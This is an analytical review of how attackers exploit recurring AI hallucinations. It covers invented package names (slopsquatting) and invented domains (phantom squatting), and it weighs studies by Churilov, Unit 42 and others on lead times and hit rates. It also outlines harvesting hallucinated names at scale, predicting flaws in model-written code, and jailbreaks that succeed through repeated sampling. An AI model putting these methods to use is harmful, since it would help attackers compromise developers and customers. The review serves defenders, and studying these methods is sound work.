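# Using a deployed AI model's own outputs to forecast where attackers will strike

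## What does it mean to forecast attacks by querying a model?

Forecasting attacks by querying a model means asking a deployed AI model the questions its users ask, recording the mistakes that recur, and treating those mistakes as places where attackers may strike. This works because a language model makes many of the same mistakes for different users. Suppose a thousand software developers ask the same coding assistant how to read a certain kind of file in Python, and it tells 300 of them to install the same nonexistent package. The install command fails at first. But if an attacker registers the package name and uploads a program under it, the command will install whatever program the attacker chose.

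Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting. In their terms, the assistant has enlarged the developers' attack surface, which is all the points where an attacker could exploit a system. A defender who had asked the assistant the same question a week earlier could have seen the name first, but the attacker could have found it the same way.

### Why many users get the same mistake

A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, so two people who type the same question can get different answers. A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary, without changing which token is most likely. The model gives each candidate token a score z, and the chance of drawing that token is proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature.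 Suppose three package names, each a single token, have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 the probabilities are about 78%, 20% and 2%, and at 2 they are about 47%, 33% and 19%.

A few queries can therefore reveal the common mistakes that a thousand developers would see, though they will miss most of the rare ones. If the assistant gives the invented name in 30% of its answers, someone who asks 20 times will see it at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.7²⁰, which is above 99.9%. A name that appears in 1% of answers would still reach about ten of the thousand developers, but 20 queries would catch it only 18% of the time.

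The invented name is a hallucination, a plausible falsehood that a model presents as fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces hallucinations to two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns the patterns of a very large body of text, but some facts follow no pattern. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays, so if the date appears only once in the training text, the model has little basis for separating it from a wrong one. The paper derives a minimum hallucination rate from this. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, the model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The later stage, post-training, is supposed to reduce such errors. But most of the tests that developers optimize for give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know",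 so a model that guesses outscores one that answers "I don't know" when it is uncertain.

That accounts for error in general, but it doesn't explain why a model would repeat the *same* error, which doesn't always happen. When Kalai and colleagues asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday on three occasions, it gave three different wrong dates. An attacker can't use an error like that, because nobody can tell which date the next user will get. Invented package names do seem to repeat, at least some of the time. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) suggests two reasons. The first is that tutorials often refer to a package by an informal name or by the name of a module inside it, and models from every company learn from much the same tutorials. The second is that models apply naming conventions where they don't hold. Either would push many answers toward one wrong name.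 Churilov did not test these explanations, but a repeated name helps an attacker whatever its cause. Reaching 300 developers takes 300 registrations if each gets a different invented name, but only one if they all get the same name.

Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered wrongly, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third by chance, and the more accurate models agreed more often. The paper also cites earlier work which found that changing a single model's temperature did not fix the lack of variety in the code it wrote.

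A multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers, though, and the evidence on open-ended questions is disputed. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 answers to each open-ended question from each of 25 models, and found that the 50 most similar answers came from about eight models on average. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) argues that much of this similarity comes from answering the same prompt. It found that 20% to 32% of answer pairs that expressed different ideas still passed the earlier paper's similarity threshold, and it leaves open whether the convergence is real. This dispute mostly doesn't affect invented package names, because an install command needs the exact name and nobody has to judge how similar two answers are. Churilov found 104 invented names that all five models in the study produced.

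### What it takes to register a name

A package registry is a public store from which programmers install shared code by name. The relevant ones here are PyPI, for Python, and npm, for JavaScript, and anyone can publish on either for free. According to its *Common questions* page, PyPI asks for a verified email address and a two-factor login, and a name may be unavailable because it matches a module that comes with Python, is too similar to an existing project, has been prohibited by the administrators, or is already held by another user. Of the more than one hundred invented names that Churilov reported to PyPI in April 2026, these rules left 41 open to registration. npm blocks names that imitate popular packages, according to its *Threats and Mitigations* page. GitHub, which owns npm, announced in July 2026 that the registry scans each new package for malware before anyone can install it,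 usually within about five minutes, and then publishes it, holds it for review or blocks it (*npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata*). Churilov's statement that neither registry reviews first-time uploads is therefore out of date for npm. The announcement mentions no check for names that models invent.

Web domains involve more parties. A registry runs each ending, such as .com, and registrars sell the names to the public. ICANN, the body that coordinates the system, has accredited more than two thousand registrars, according to its *The Domain Name Registration Process* (2023). The buyer, or registrant, must supply a name, postal address, email address and phone number. InterNIC explains that anyone in the world may register a .com, .net or .org name, while the rules for country endings such as .uk vary. Names go to whoever applies first, and registries generally do not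 assess whether the applicant has a right to the name, according to CENTR's *How do disputes about domain names get resolved?*. Registrars set their own fees. According to the price list reported by Domain Name Wire (2026), they have had to pay the registry $10.97 a year for each .com name since November 1, 2026. Under the rules described in ICANN's *Public Comment* notice, registrars have 15 days after registration to validate the buyer's contact details, so a domain may be in use before anyone has checked them. Some registries are stricter. *INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025) notes that the registry for Denmark's .dk verifies identities and that those for .eu, .nl and .be use machine learning to flag suspicious names before they go live.

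Even small fees seem to deter criminals. Nosyk and colleagues studied about 28,000 domains that phishers had registered, and found that each dollar off the price was associated with 49% more malicious registrations, and strict registration rules with 63% fewer. Other differences between registrars may explain part of these associations. Churilov puts the cost of collecting roughly 200,000 model answers at about $1,160. After that, registering packages takes time but is free, whereas a thousand .com domains would cost about $11,000 a year at the wholesale price.

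The time needn't be long either. PyPI's *Prohibiting inbox.ru email domain registrations* (2025) reports that in the summer of 2025 somebody used more than 250 new accounts to publish 1,525 empty projects on PyPI in about two weeks. The administrators learned of it from a user whose language model had recommended a project that did not exist. PyPI removed the projects and now also rejects disposable email addresses. Much of its protection still comes after publication. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook reports that PyPI's small team handled over 2,000 malware reports in 2025 and closed 92% of them within a day.

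### Three things to forecast

Names are the easiest to forecast. The forecaster asks a model many realistic questions, collects every package name in the answers, looks each one up in the registry and keeps those that do not exist. Anyone with access to the model can do this. The same procedure works for web addresses. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls an attack "phantom squatting" when someone registers a domain that a model has made up.

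A second kind of forecast is about flaws in the code that a model will write. If a model repeatedly builds login pages with the same weakness, then a website built with that model that has a login page may well have that weakness too. In *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software*, Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026) had models generate applications, scanned the code for flaws, and built a table of which visible features occurred with which hidden flaws. Someone with the table can predict a website's flaws from its visible features, without seeing the source code. Across six models, they reported average attack success of up to 85.67% on types of website left out of the table. An outsider can make such a table for any model that is open to the public, but using it also requires knowing or guessing which model built the site.

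Forecasts of the third kind estimate which requests will get past a model's safeguards, and how often. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Because the model samples its answers, a jailbreak that fails once may work on the hundredth try. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures a query's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer to it shows the bad behavior. If n queries have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance that at least one produces the behavior is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). If every query has an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, a test of 1,000 queries has about a 1% chance of showing the behavior, while a million queries from users will almost certainly produce it. Elicitation probabilities vary widely among real queries, and Jones and colleagues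 find that the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities.

Outsiders can repeat a query of their own and count the failures, but they lack the developer's record of what users send and how often. The forecasts of Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and developers can partly meet that condition with data from a trial release. Jones and colleagues generated their misuse queries with a model. An outsider could do the same, but the forecast would then hold for queries like the generated ones and might be wrong for the public's queries.

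### What makes a forecast useful

A forecast's lead time is how much warning it gives a defender, measured from the forecast to the attacker's first step, such as registering the name. The hit rate is the share of forecasts that come true. For a watchlist, a list of forecast names that a defender monitors for registration, the hit rate is the share of names that attackers go on to use.

Neither figure means much without a base rate, which is how often the same thing happens to comparable items that nobody forecast. People register plausible names all the time. If attackers use 1% of the names on a watchlist and also 1% of equally plausible names that no model produced, the model has not improved the forecast. Published results often lack this comparison. Churilov found that 25 of 2,282 names invented by models, about 1%, acquired an owner within roughly six months, but the study included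 no other names. Registration also doesn't prove an attack, since researchers and defenders reserve names too.

Finally, the warning must reach somebody who can act on it. A registry can prohibit a package name, a company can buy a domain before an attacker does (defensive registration), and a model's developer can change the model.

An example with invented numbers shows how much these measures can differ for the same forecast. A bank's security team collects 10,000 unregistered .com domains that a model presents as the bank's own. Over the next year, other people register 200 of them, and attackers use 20 of those for phishing. The median lead time for these 20 is 120 days, which sounds excellent, but it leaves out the other 9,980 names, which were false alarms. The hit rate is 0.2%. The list is still informative, because attackers used only five of 10,000 equally plausible names that the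 model never produced. The forecast names were therefore four times as likely to be used by attackers.

The forecast's value depends on how the bank uses it. Buying all 10,000 names at the wholesale price would cost $109,700 a year, or $5,485 for each attack prevented, assuming the attackers don't pick other names. Suppose the team instead buys only the 400 names the model repeats most often, and these include eight of the 20. The hit rate rises to 2% and the cost falls to about $550 per attack prevented, but 12 attacks go ahead. The team could also buy nothing and investigate each name only when somebody registers it. It would then have 200 cases to investigate instead of 10,000, and one in ten would be a real attack. But the 120 days would already have passed, so the bank would have only the time between the registration and the first victim to act.

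## Do models invent the same package names, and do attackers register them?

A watchlist of invented package names is useful only if models keep producing the same names and attackers register them. Researchers have fairly good evidence that models repeat names, but much less that attackers pick names because models repeat them.

### What the models of 2024 invented

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues ran the first large study, *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), and presented it at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They gave 16 models about 19,200 Python coding questions each, and gave 14 of those models the same number of JavaScript questions, which produced 576,000 code samples. Half of the questions came from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers ask each other for help. A language model wrote the other half from descriptions of popular packages.

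It's hard to tell from code which packages it needs, because a package's name in the code can differ from its name in the registry. For example, Python programs load the image package Pillow with the line "import PIL". So the researchers looked for install commands in the answers, asked each model which packages its own code needed, and asked it which packages would help with the original question. They counted a name as a hallucination if it was missing from lists of all packages on PyPI and npm in January 2024. Install commands appeared in only 7% of the output, so most of the names must have come from the two follow-up questions. A developer who never asked such a question would have seen fewer of them.

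The models named packages 2.23 million times, and in 440,445 cases, or 19.7%, the package did not exist. These cases included 205,474 different invented names. The average rate of invented packages was 5.2% for OpenAI's commercial models and 21.7% for the open models. These rates are for 2024 models, which Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) called "already dated" in *Package Hallucinations*.

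To find out whether names recur, the researchers sampled 500 questions that had led to an invented name and asked each one ten more times. In 43% of cases the same name came back all ten times, and in 39% it never came back. Seeing a name once therefore tells a forecaster little about how often it recurs, but asking the question ten more times takes little effort and gives much better evidence. A name that comes back all ten times very probably appears in more than 74% of answers to that question, since a name that appeared in exactly 74% would do so only about 5% of the time. Getting no repeats is less informative, since ten tries will more often than not miss a name that appears in 5% of answers.

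This test covered four models, only Python, and one wording of each question. Developers phrase the same request in many ways, and the study did not measure whether models still invent the same name when the question is reworded.

A defender could not have found most of these names without querying a model. Registries have long dealt with typosquatting, in which an attacker registers a misspelling of a popular package, but only 13.4% of the invented Python names were within two characters of a real package. Nearly half differed from every real name by six characters or more. Real JavaScript packages that the models had recommended for Python made up 8.7% of the invented names. Packages that had disappeared from PyPI made up only 0.17%, which surprised the researchers.

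Different models mostly invented different names. Of the names invented by the 16 models, 81% appeared in only one model's output, even though the group included three versions of GPT and several of CodeLlama. A watchlist built from one model's answers would mainly have helped the people who used that model. But the 81% counts each name once, no matter how often it came up, and the names that several models shared were also the common ones.

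### What five models of 2026 had in common

Churilov put the same questions to five newer models: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, and DeepSeek V3.2. Each model answered each question once in late April 2026, giving 199,840 answers in total. For version 4 of the paper, in November 2026, Churilov looked up every candidate name on the live registries in two rounds at least 12 hours apart, using two methods each time. A name counted as invented if no such package had existed when the model wrote it.

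The models invented between 3.6% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.0% (GPT-5.4-mini) of the packages they mentioned. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model, invented 4.8%. Depending on the model, between 2.2% and 3.4% of answers contained at least one invented package. GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest share of such answers, partly because it declined or returned no usable code for 31.5% of the questions.

Churilov concludes that the newer models are about level with the best commercial models of 2024. I put less weight on that comparison than Churilov does.

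Spracklen and colleagues asked the models which packages were needed and deliberately did not take names from import lines. Churilov took names from both install commands and import lines and asked no follow-up questions. The old questions have been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have been trained on them, which would lower their rates. The study also did not test coding agents that can look up a package before recommending it.

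Churilov compares two models' lists of invented names using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of names on both lists divided by the number of distinct names across the two lists. It is 0 when the lists share nothing and 1 when they are identical. The average across the ten pairs of models was 0.219. At that similarity, two lists of 600 names would share about 216 names, more than a third of each list. The most similar pair, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, shared 344 of their 1,005 distinct names, a similarity of 0.342. The least similar pair had a similarity of 0.173.

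All five models invented 104 of the names, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. These make up less than 5% of the 2,282 different names in the study, but they account for 2,699 (42%) of the 6,363 times that a model named a nonexistent package. Each of the 104 came up 26 times on average, and each of the other names fewer than two times. Since each model answered each question only once, most of those repeats must have come from different questions. So models repeat at least some names when the wording changes, and even when the task does.

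The shared names are also easier to guess without a model, because 54 of the 104 are a single character away from a real package. A defender who listed close misspellings of every package would catch these 54, but the list would also include a vast number of names that no model produces.

Churilov proposes two causes for shared names: loose naming in tutorials and naming conventions that models apply too widely. The JavaScript framework Ember provides a clear example of the second. It ships modules with names such as @ember/service inside its main package, but on npm a name of that form normally belongs to a separate package, so models tell people to install the module as if it were one. Four of the 104 names are of this kind, and nobody outside Ember can register them. If Churilov is right about the causes, one company retraining its own model would not stop other companies' models from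 making the same mistake.

### Why the figures of 127 and 53 are wrong

Many people still repeat numbers from earlier versions of Churilov's paper, even though version 4 replaces them. For example, *Slopsquatting Is Not Over* (2026), from July, reported that all five models had invented the same 127 names and that 53 of those were still free to register. An October conference abstract on the Open Source Security Foundation's site (OpenSSF, 2026) also used older numbers, giving hallucination rates of 4.62% to 6.10%.

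The earlier versions checked names against package lists from 2025, so they counted any package published later as invented. They also treated the name in an import line as a package name, so a model that correctly used a real package appeared to have invented one if the import name wasn't on the lists. The figure of 127 also didn't match the study's data, which contained 139 shared names under the old method. Of those 139, 26 came only from correct import lines, five belonged to packages that already existed, and Churilov dropped four more for other reasons, which leaves 104.

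The 53 combined the 41 names that PyPI's rules left open to registration with 12 npm names that the security company Socket judged to be open. All 12 npm names are still among the 104. But PyPI did not identify the 41, and 33 of the PyPI names on the old list have since dropped out, so Churilov gives no new total.

Churilov probably miscounted some import names of real packages as hallucinations, because the table used to recognize them covers only about 1,157 common ones. The miscounted names are mostly ones that few models produce.

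### Smaller models

The smaller models that many developers run on their own computers still seem to invent packages much more often. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some with fewer than two billion parameters, and found that 24.7% of the Python packages they named did not exist. The figure would have been 32.3% if the researchers had not excluded the modules that come with Python itself.

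In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) gave 300 Python requests to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and let it try again if its first answer contained a suspicious package name. On routine work such as data engineering and security scripts, both answers contained such a name for 0% to 10% of requests. On requests designed to tempt the model into inventing names, such as asking for the newest library for a task, the rate was 40% to 73%. An attacker looking for names would presumably use the tempting requests, but those names are of little use unless ordinary developers make similar requests.

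When the small model failed, the researchers passed the request to Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model from the same family. It gave a clean answer in only 14 of 85 cases, so it failed about 84% of the time. The paper cites this as a reason to pair models from different families. But any suspicious name counted as a failure, even if it differed from the small model's, and these requests had already proved difficult. A model from another family might have failed just as often, but none was tested on them.

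Raj and Sahu also report that half of the suspicious names already existed on PyPI, and describe them as squats or low-quality lookalikes, but the evidence doesn't support that description. The classifier that flagged them relied mostly on how many maintainers a package lists and whether it links to GitHub. Its 90 flags on existing packages included 36 for "pil", ten for "faiss" and one for "skimage", which are the import names of well-known projects. More than half of the flags may therefore come from confusing import names with package names, which also inflated Churilov's earlier figures.

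### What happened to the 2,282 names

By November 7, 2026, somebody had registered 25 of Churilov's 2,282 names, 22 on PyPI and three on npm. One of the npm packages carried malware, and npm removed it. Two other packages were empty, and the publisher of one called it a name reservation. The remaining 22 packages contain files that Churilov did not inspect.

A defender who started watching all 2,282 names on April 30 would have received 25 alerts over the next 191 days, or about one every eight days, which is a manageable workload. One alert would have led to malware and two to empty packages, and the defender would have had to open the other 22 packages to learn whether they were malicious. The share of watched names that led to malware is therefore at least 0.04%, or one name, and at most 1%, in the unlikely case that all 22 were malicious. As a share of alerts, the range is 4% to 92%.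 Inspecting those 22 packages would narrow it greatly, but nobody has reported doing so.

Registration alone doesn't show that anyone meant harm. Researchers and defenders reserve names too, and a programmer with a new project may choose a name that sounds right, as the names models invent often do. A malware record doesn't prove intent to harm either. According to OpenSourceMalware (2026), a group that tracks malicious packages, between 25% and 41% of the malicious packages added to the public database OSV from October 2024 to January 2025 came from people hunting for bug bounties, the rewards companies pay for reports of security holes.

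The lead time looks better than the hit rate. Churilov had published one of the 25 names in an earlier version of the paper. The 24 unpublished names were registered a median of 89 days after April 30, and the earliest after 13 days. The malicious package used one of these 24 names, so a defender would have had at least 13 days' warning.

But the median is weak evidence of how fast attackers move. If people registered the names at a steady rate for 191 days, the median would be about 95 days whatever their motives, and if Churilov had stopped tracking registrations after 100 days, it would have been around 50. Slow, unrelated registrations would produce a median close to the observed 89 days, but so would a few attackers working through the names at random, so the median can't distinguish between the two.

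Attackers apparently did not prefer the names that every model invents. People registered one of the 104 shared names (1.0%) and 24 of the other 2,178 (1.1%), even though an earlier list of the shared names was accidentally public the whole time. If attackers were choosing names by querying popular models, they would probably favor the shared ones, because one registration would then reach the most developers. The one shared name that was registered led to an empty package, so a defender who had watched only the 104 would have had almost no work but would have missed the malware.

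Registry rules explain part of this, because they made many of the shared names impossible to register. The numbers are also small. Still, the result does not support shortening the watchlist to the names that the most models share. That list would cover the names developers are most likely to see, but on this evidence it would not pick out the ones people are most likely to register.

Churilov also found that at least 23 of the names the models suggested had already been used for malware. Thirteen were on npm, which had replaced the packages with placeholders before Churilov queried the models, and ten were on PyPI, where the packages are gone. The attacks came before the queries, so the queries didn't forecast them. The overlap also doesn't show that the malware authors got the names from a model, since malware authors and models might produce the same plausible names independently. Repeating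 the study with models released before the malware appeared could test whether models were already suggesting those names.

### Three packages

Articles about slopsquatting often cite the same few packages. It matters whether anyone had forecast each name before somebody registered it.

*Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* (Willison, 2024) reports that Bar Lanyado, then a researcher at Lasso Security, put 2,500 programming questions to several models, which repeatedly told people to install a Python package called huggingface-cli. The tool is real, but it comes in a package with a different name. Lanyado registered the invented name around the start of 2024, uploaded a harmless package, and counted 30,000 downloads in three months. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* gives a lower figure of more than 15,000 between December 2023 and March 2024. Because automated scanners download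 every new package, Lanyado also uploaded one with a meaningless name for comparison.

The test showed that a name found by querying models could attract thousands of installations, but models may not have caused all of them. Alibaba had put the mistaken command into the installation instructions for one of its projects, according to a report from The Register in the AI Incident Database, and anyone who followed those instructions would have installed Lanyado's package without asking a model. Because Lanyado registered the name himself, we also can't tell from this case whether an attacker would have found it, or how long that would have taken.

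Eriksen (2026) found the second package, **react-codeshift**, without querying a model. As described in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, he searched npm and GitHub for commands that download and run a package, then checked whether the packages existed. This one did not, but more than 200 code repositories contained instructions for people or AI agents to run it. Eriksen traced the name to 47 "skills" (files of instructions for AI agents) uploaded together on October 17, 2025. A language model had written them, and it seems to have merged the names of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod. Other people then copied the files, and one translated them into Japanese.

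Eriksen registered the name on January 14, 2026, when 237 repositories already contained it. An unwanted package normally gets 60 to 100 downloads from scanners on its first day and none afterwards. This one kept getting one to four a day, which Eriksen attributes to AI agents following the skill files. That seems likely, but download counts don't show who is downloading, and some of the downloads could have come from people who copied the command.

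Eriksen also made a forecast, but of a different kind from Lanyado's. Eriksen's method finds names that are already in circulation, so there is some evidence that people will try to install each one, but the warning comes later. For almost three months, anyone who searched GitHub could have found react-codeshift and registered it, but no attacker did.

Security companies classed the package **unused-imports** as malware, but the case involves no published forecast. The real package is eslint-plugin-unused-imports. Koi Security (2025) found the shorter name among 126 npm packages in a campaign it named PhantomRaven, which began in August 2025. The packages looked empty, but when installed they fetched code from an outside server, and that code collected information about the user's machine. OSV (2025) lists unused-imports as malicious, and Durnas's *What is Slopsquatting?* reports that it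 was still getting 233 downloads a week in early February 2026.

Koi Security says the campaign's author chose names that models hallucinate, but it shows no answer from any model and says only that an assistant "might suggest" the short form. People might also shorten the name themselves. *The Return of PhantomRaven* (Misal and Raj, 2026), from the security company Endor Labs, reports 88 more packages from the same author and also calls the strategy slopsquatting. Yet it describes some of the names as a bet that *developers* would leave off the first part of a package's name. Durnas, of the security company Aikido, is more careful and says nobody can prove what the author intended.

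The author may not have been an attacker. In March 2026 the author contacted Endor Labs, denied any malicious intent, and said the data was meant to show companies that they were vulnerable and to support bug bounty reports. Misal and Raj note that no passwords or other secrets appear to have left the victims' machines, and they softened the language of their article. They also point out that the packages collected far more than such a demonstration needed, and that the author kept changing account names. Whatever the motive, this counts as a case that querying could have predicted only if someone shows that a model produced the name before August 2025.

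### The npm flood of August 2026

In early August 2026, somebody published more than 700 malicious packages on npm within 48 hours. OpenSourceMalware called this slopsquatting in *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages*. If that label were right, this would be by far the largest known case, and strong evidence that attackers were registering invented names in bulk.

The article's title makes a stronger claim than its text, which says that the packages "appear to use AI slop squatted, or randomly generated" names. This wording leaves open the possibility that no model was involved, and the article reports no test of any model. The Hacker News (2026) repeated the quoted phrase.

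Sonatype, which also tracks malicious packages, gives a simpler account in *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* (2026). Sonatype found that the attacker seemed to have automated the creation of accounts and packages, and had built many of the names by combining words with terms such as "bigops" and "bnpl", short for "buy now, pay later". Neither this report nor Socket's *Flooding Dropper* (2026), which counts 789 different packages, mentions names that models invent. The attacker might have used a language model to generate the combinations, but that wouldn't be slopsquatting, which depends on the developer's model recommending the name.

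Churilov's data allow a rough check. The five models had invented 536 npm names in April, and only three of those names were taken by November, so at most a handful of the flood's 789 names can have been on that list. This is weak evidence, because 536 names are a small sample of what models could invent, and probably few of the questions concerned payment software. A better test would be to ask several models for help with the tasks the malicious packages were described as performing, and see whether they suggest any of the 789 names. The test would need models released before August 2026, because newer ones may have been trained on reports of the attack that include the names.

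## How much warning did predicted web domains give?

The record looks better for web domains than for Churilov's package names, which led to only one known case of malware. Unit 42 reports several cases in which an attacker registered a domain weeks after a model produced it, with up to 51 days of warning. The order of events is clear in most of these cases. But the published results don't show how often such forecasts come true, or whether they could have been made without a model.

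### Asking a chatbot where to log in

In July 2025, Netcraft, a company that finds phishing sites and gets them taken down, published an early test in *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*. Researchers asked models from the GPT-4.1 family where to log in to 50 brands, using simple questions a customer might ask after losing a bookmark. The answers contained 131 different hostnames on 97 domains. (In login.example.com, the whole name is the hostname, and example.com is the domain that someone must register.) Of the 97 domains, 64 belonged to the right brand and five to unrelated businesses. The other 28 were unregistered, inactive or parked (owned by someone who has not built a real site there).

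Netcraft's numbers don't support its conclusion that over a third of users could end up on a website that doesn't belong to the brand, because each domain counts once no matter how often the models gave it. Suppose a model gives the right address in 95 of 100 answers and a different wrong one in each of the other five. Five of the six domains would be wrong, but only 5% of users would see one. The 28 domains also mix names that anyone could have bought with names that already had an owner. Security Boulevard's *Report Finds LLMs Are Prone to Be Exploited by Phishing Campaigns* (2025) described the whole 34% as owned by some other entity, although an unregistered domain has no owner.

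Netcraft also found that Perplexity, an AI search engine, had put a phishing page at the top of its answer to a question about Wells Fargo's login address. The attacker had already built the page on Google Sites, a free hosting service, so a list of unregistered domains would not have included it. Netcraft doesn't report whether anybody later bought any of the 28 domains, so its test can't be used to measure lead time.

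Academic researchers have also found nonexistent domains in AI-generated code. In *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain*, Li and Gao (2025) gave four GPT and Llama models 439,138 prompts built from programming questions, and found such domains in the code for every programming language they tested. If a program loads part of its code from such a domain, whoever registers the domain can change what the program does.

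Newer models still make up domains for some brands. Mashood and Nabeel (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason About Brand Ownership?*, asked four models to list exactly 50 domains for each of 36 frequently impersonated brands. Working from memory, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with 82% of its answers belonging to the brand, while the later Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 54%. Asking for exactly 50 encourages models to invent domains when a brand has few, and the results were worst for companies such as Fastly and Roblox, which have few publicly known domains. Netcraft likewise found more errors for credit unions and regional banks than for global brands. Models may therefore invent the most domains for the organizations that appear least in their training text.

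### What Unit 42 did

Unit 42's *Phantom Squatting*, published on June 30, 2026, covers 913 brands in sectors including finance, healthcare, government and gambling. An AI agent researched each brand and wrote prompts about its services, roughly 750 per brand and 685,339 in total. Two small, inexpensive models answered the prompts at temperatures of 0.1, 0.7 and 1.5. Unit 42 doesn't name the models, but describes one as a "mini-class" model from April 2025 and the other as a "lite-class" model from June 2025.

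Unlike Netcraft, Unit 42 designed its prompts to exploit known weaknesses, such as a model's tendency to accept a false assumption in a question. It also ignored any answer that contained no address. Its rates therefore apply to someone searching for invented domains, and customers asking ordinary questions would probably see fewer of them.

The answers contained about 2.1 million different addresses, of which 809,455 (37%) did not exist. The share was 44.6% for the mini-class model and 27.5% for the lite-class one. It was 43.1% at the highest temperature, 32.5% at the middle setting and 34.6% at the lowest. Since the share was still high at the lowest temperature, random sampling can't explain most of these errors, and the invented address must often have been among the model's most likely answers.

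Security systems had already flagged another 13,229 of the addresses (0.61%) as malicious, about two thirds of them for spreading malware and 16% for phishing. These addresses are a problem for anyone who follows a model's links, but they don't count as forecasts because the sites were already known to be harmful. A model could have learned such an address from its training text, possibly before the site turned malicious.

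For the forecast, Unit 42 put the unregistered domains on a watchlist and compared it with records of new registrations. When a domain on the list was registered, Unit 42 checked its owner and content. If the owner was harmless, such as the brand itself, it removed the domain from the list.

Unit 42 says the watchlist holds about 250,000 domains that an attacker could register, which is hard to reconcile with its other figures. It classes 49.7% of the 809,455 nonexistent addresses as wrong pages on real domains and 39.5% as invented subdomains of existing domains, such as billing.example.com when example.com has no billing site. An outsider can't register either kind because the underlying domain already has an owner. The remaining 10.8%, about 87,630 addresses, had unregistered root domains. Each address has only one root domain, so these addresses can yield at most about 87,630 domains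 for the watchlist.

A possible explanation comes from one of Unit 42's own examples, in which the models produced an address beginning with "admin." on an unregistered domain. If Unit 42 counted addresses like this as invented subdomains, the 39.5% would include many registrable domains, despite the description. Up to about 407,000 addresses would then be available, enough to yield 250,000 names. Alternatively, the 250,000 might include domains that already had owners. The report doesn't contain enough information to tell which explanation is right, so the size of the watchlist is uncertain by a factor of almost three.

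### The six cases

Unit 42 gives a lead time for six domains.

| Organization impersonated | Lead time | What Unit 42 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Postal service's online marketplace | 23 days | Models produced it on March 8, 2026; attacker registered it on March 31 and ran a phishing site |
| National postal delivery service | 51 days | Models produced it on February 18, 2026; attacker registered it on April 10 and offered a malicious Android app |
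| Sports betting company | 45 days | Copy of the company's site, aimed at Bangladesh, that collected logins |
| Competing betting company | 40 days | Same attacker and site design, registered within the same 18 minutes |
| Regional European bank | 35 days | Somebody registered the domain again; no attack described |
| Large bank in the United Arab Emirates | None | Attacker registered it on April 1, 2025, 11 months before the models produced it |

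Unit 42 describes the 23-day case most fully. On March 8, 2026, the two models produced 13 addresses on a domain that resembled a national postal service's online marketplace. The domain came up at all three temperatures. On March 31 somebody registered it and put up a copy of the marketplace that collected card details, bank transfers and identity documents. The operator could also use a control panel to pass on the one-time passwords that victims typed in. Unit 42 noticed the registration the same day. It recovered the attacker's software, called Montana Empire, and found a project folder left by an AI coding assistant. Session logs showed that the attacker had used the assistant to copy real shop pages and write the code behind the fake site.

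In the 51-day case, the models produced an address on February 18 for what looked like a national postal service's app. Five of the six combinations of model and temperature produced it. On April 10 an attacker registered the domain and immediately put up an imitation of the service's website, with an invented 4.8-star rating and a claim of more than two million users. Visitors who downloaded the app got malware. Unit 42 detected the site within hours.

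The two betting domains are best counted as one event, since one attacker bought both within 18 minutes. Their lead times differ by five days only because the models produced the names on different days. Lead time depends on when the defender asks as well as when the attacker acts. Both models had been available since June 2025. If they would have produced the postal app's domain then, a defender who asked that month would have had about ten months of warning instead of 51 days. The end of the study also limits the lead times it could record, as it does with Churilov's median. A name first produced on February 18 could have shown a lead time of at most 132 days by the time the study came out.

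The report's summary says that forecasts came 18 to 51 days before registration, but the shortest lead time among the cases described is 23 days. A list of domains at the end of the report includes one more, which apparently imitates an employee benefits site. That domain might be the 18-day case, but Unit 42 doesn't say whether it is.

That leaves four domains, from at most three attackers, for which Unit 42 describes both a forecast and a later attack.

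### How many forecasts didn't come true?

Unit 42 gives no hit rate. It doesn't say how many names on the watchlist were registered, how many alerts its analysts had to check, or how many of those alerts involved an attack. Five of the disclosed domains were bought after the models produced them. That is one in 50,000 if the total is 250,000 names, or about one in 17,500 if it is 87,630. The real rate could be much higher, because Unit 42 may have described only some of its cases. Churilov, by contrast, reported the size of the list and the number of names registered.

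*PhishReplicant* (2023), which describes an earlier system for finding phishing domains, gives a fuller account. It reports that the system flagged 3,498 domains in four weeks and that 2,821 of them (81%) hosted phishing within a month. A security team can use these figures to judge how likely an alert is to be right. The system's task was easier, though, because the domains already existed when it judged them.

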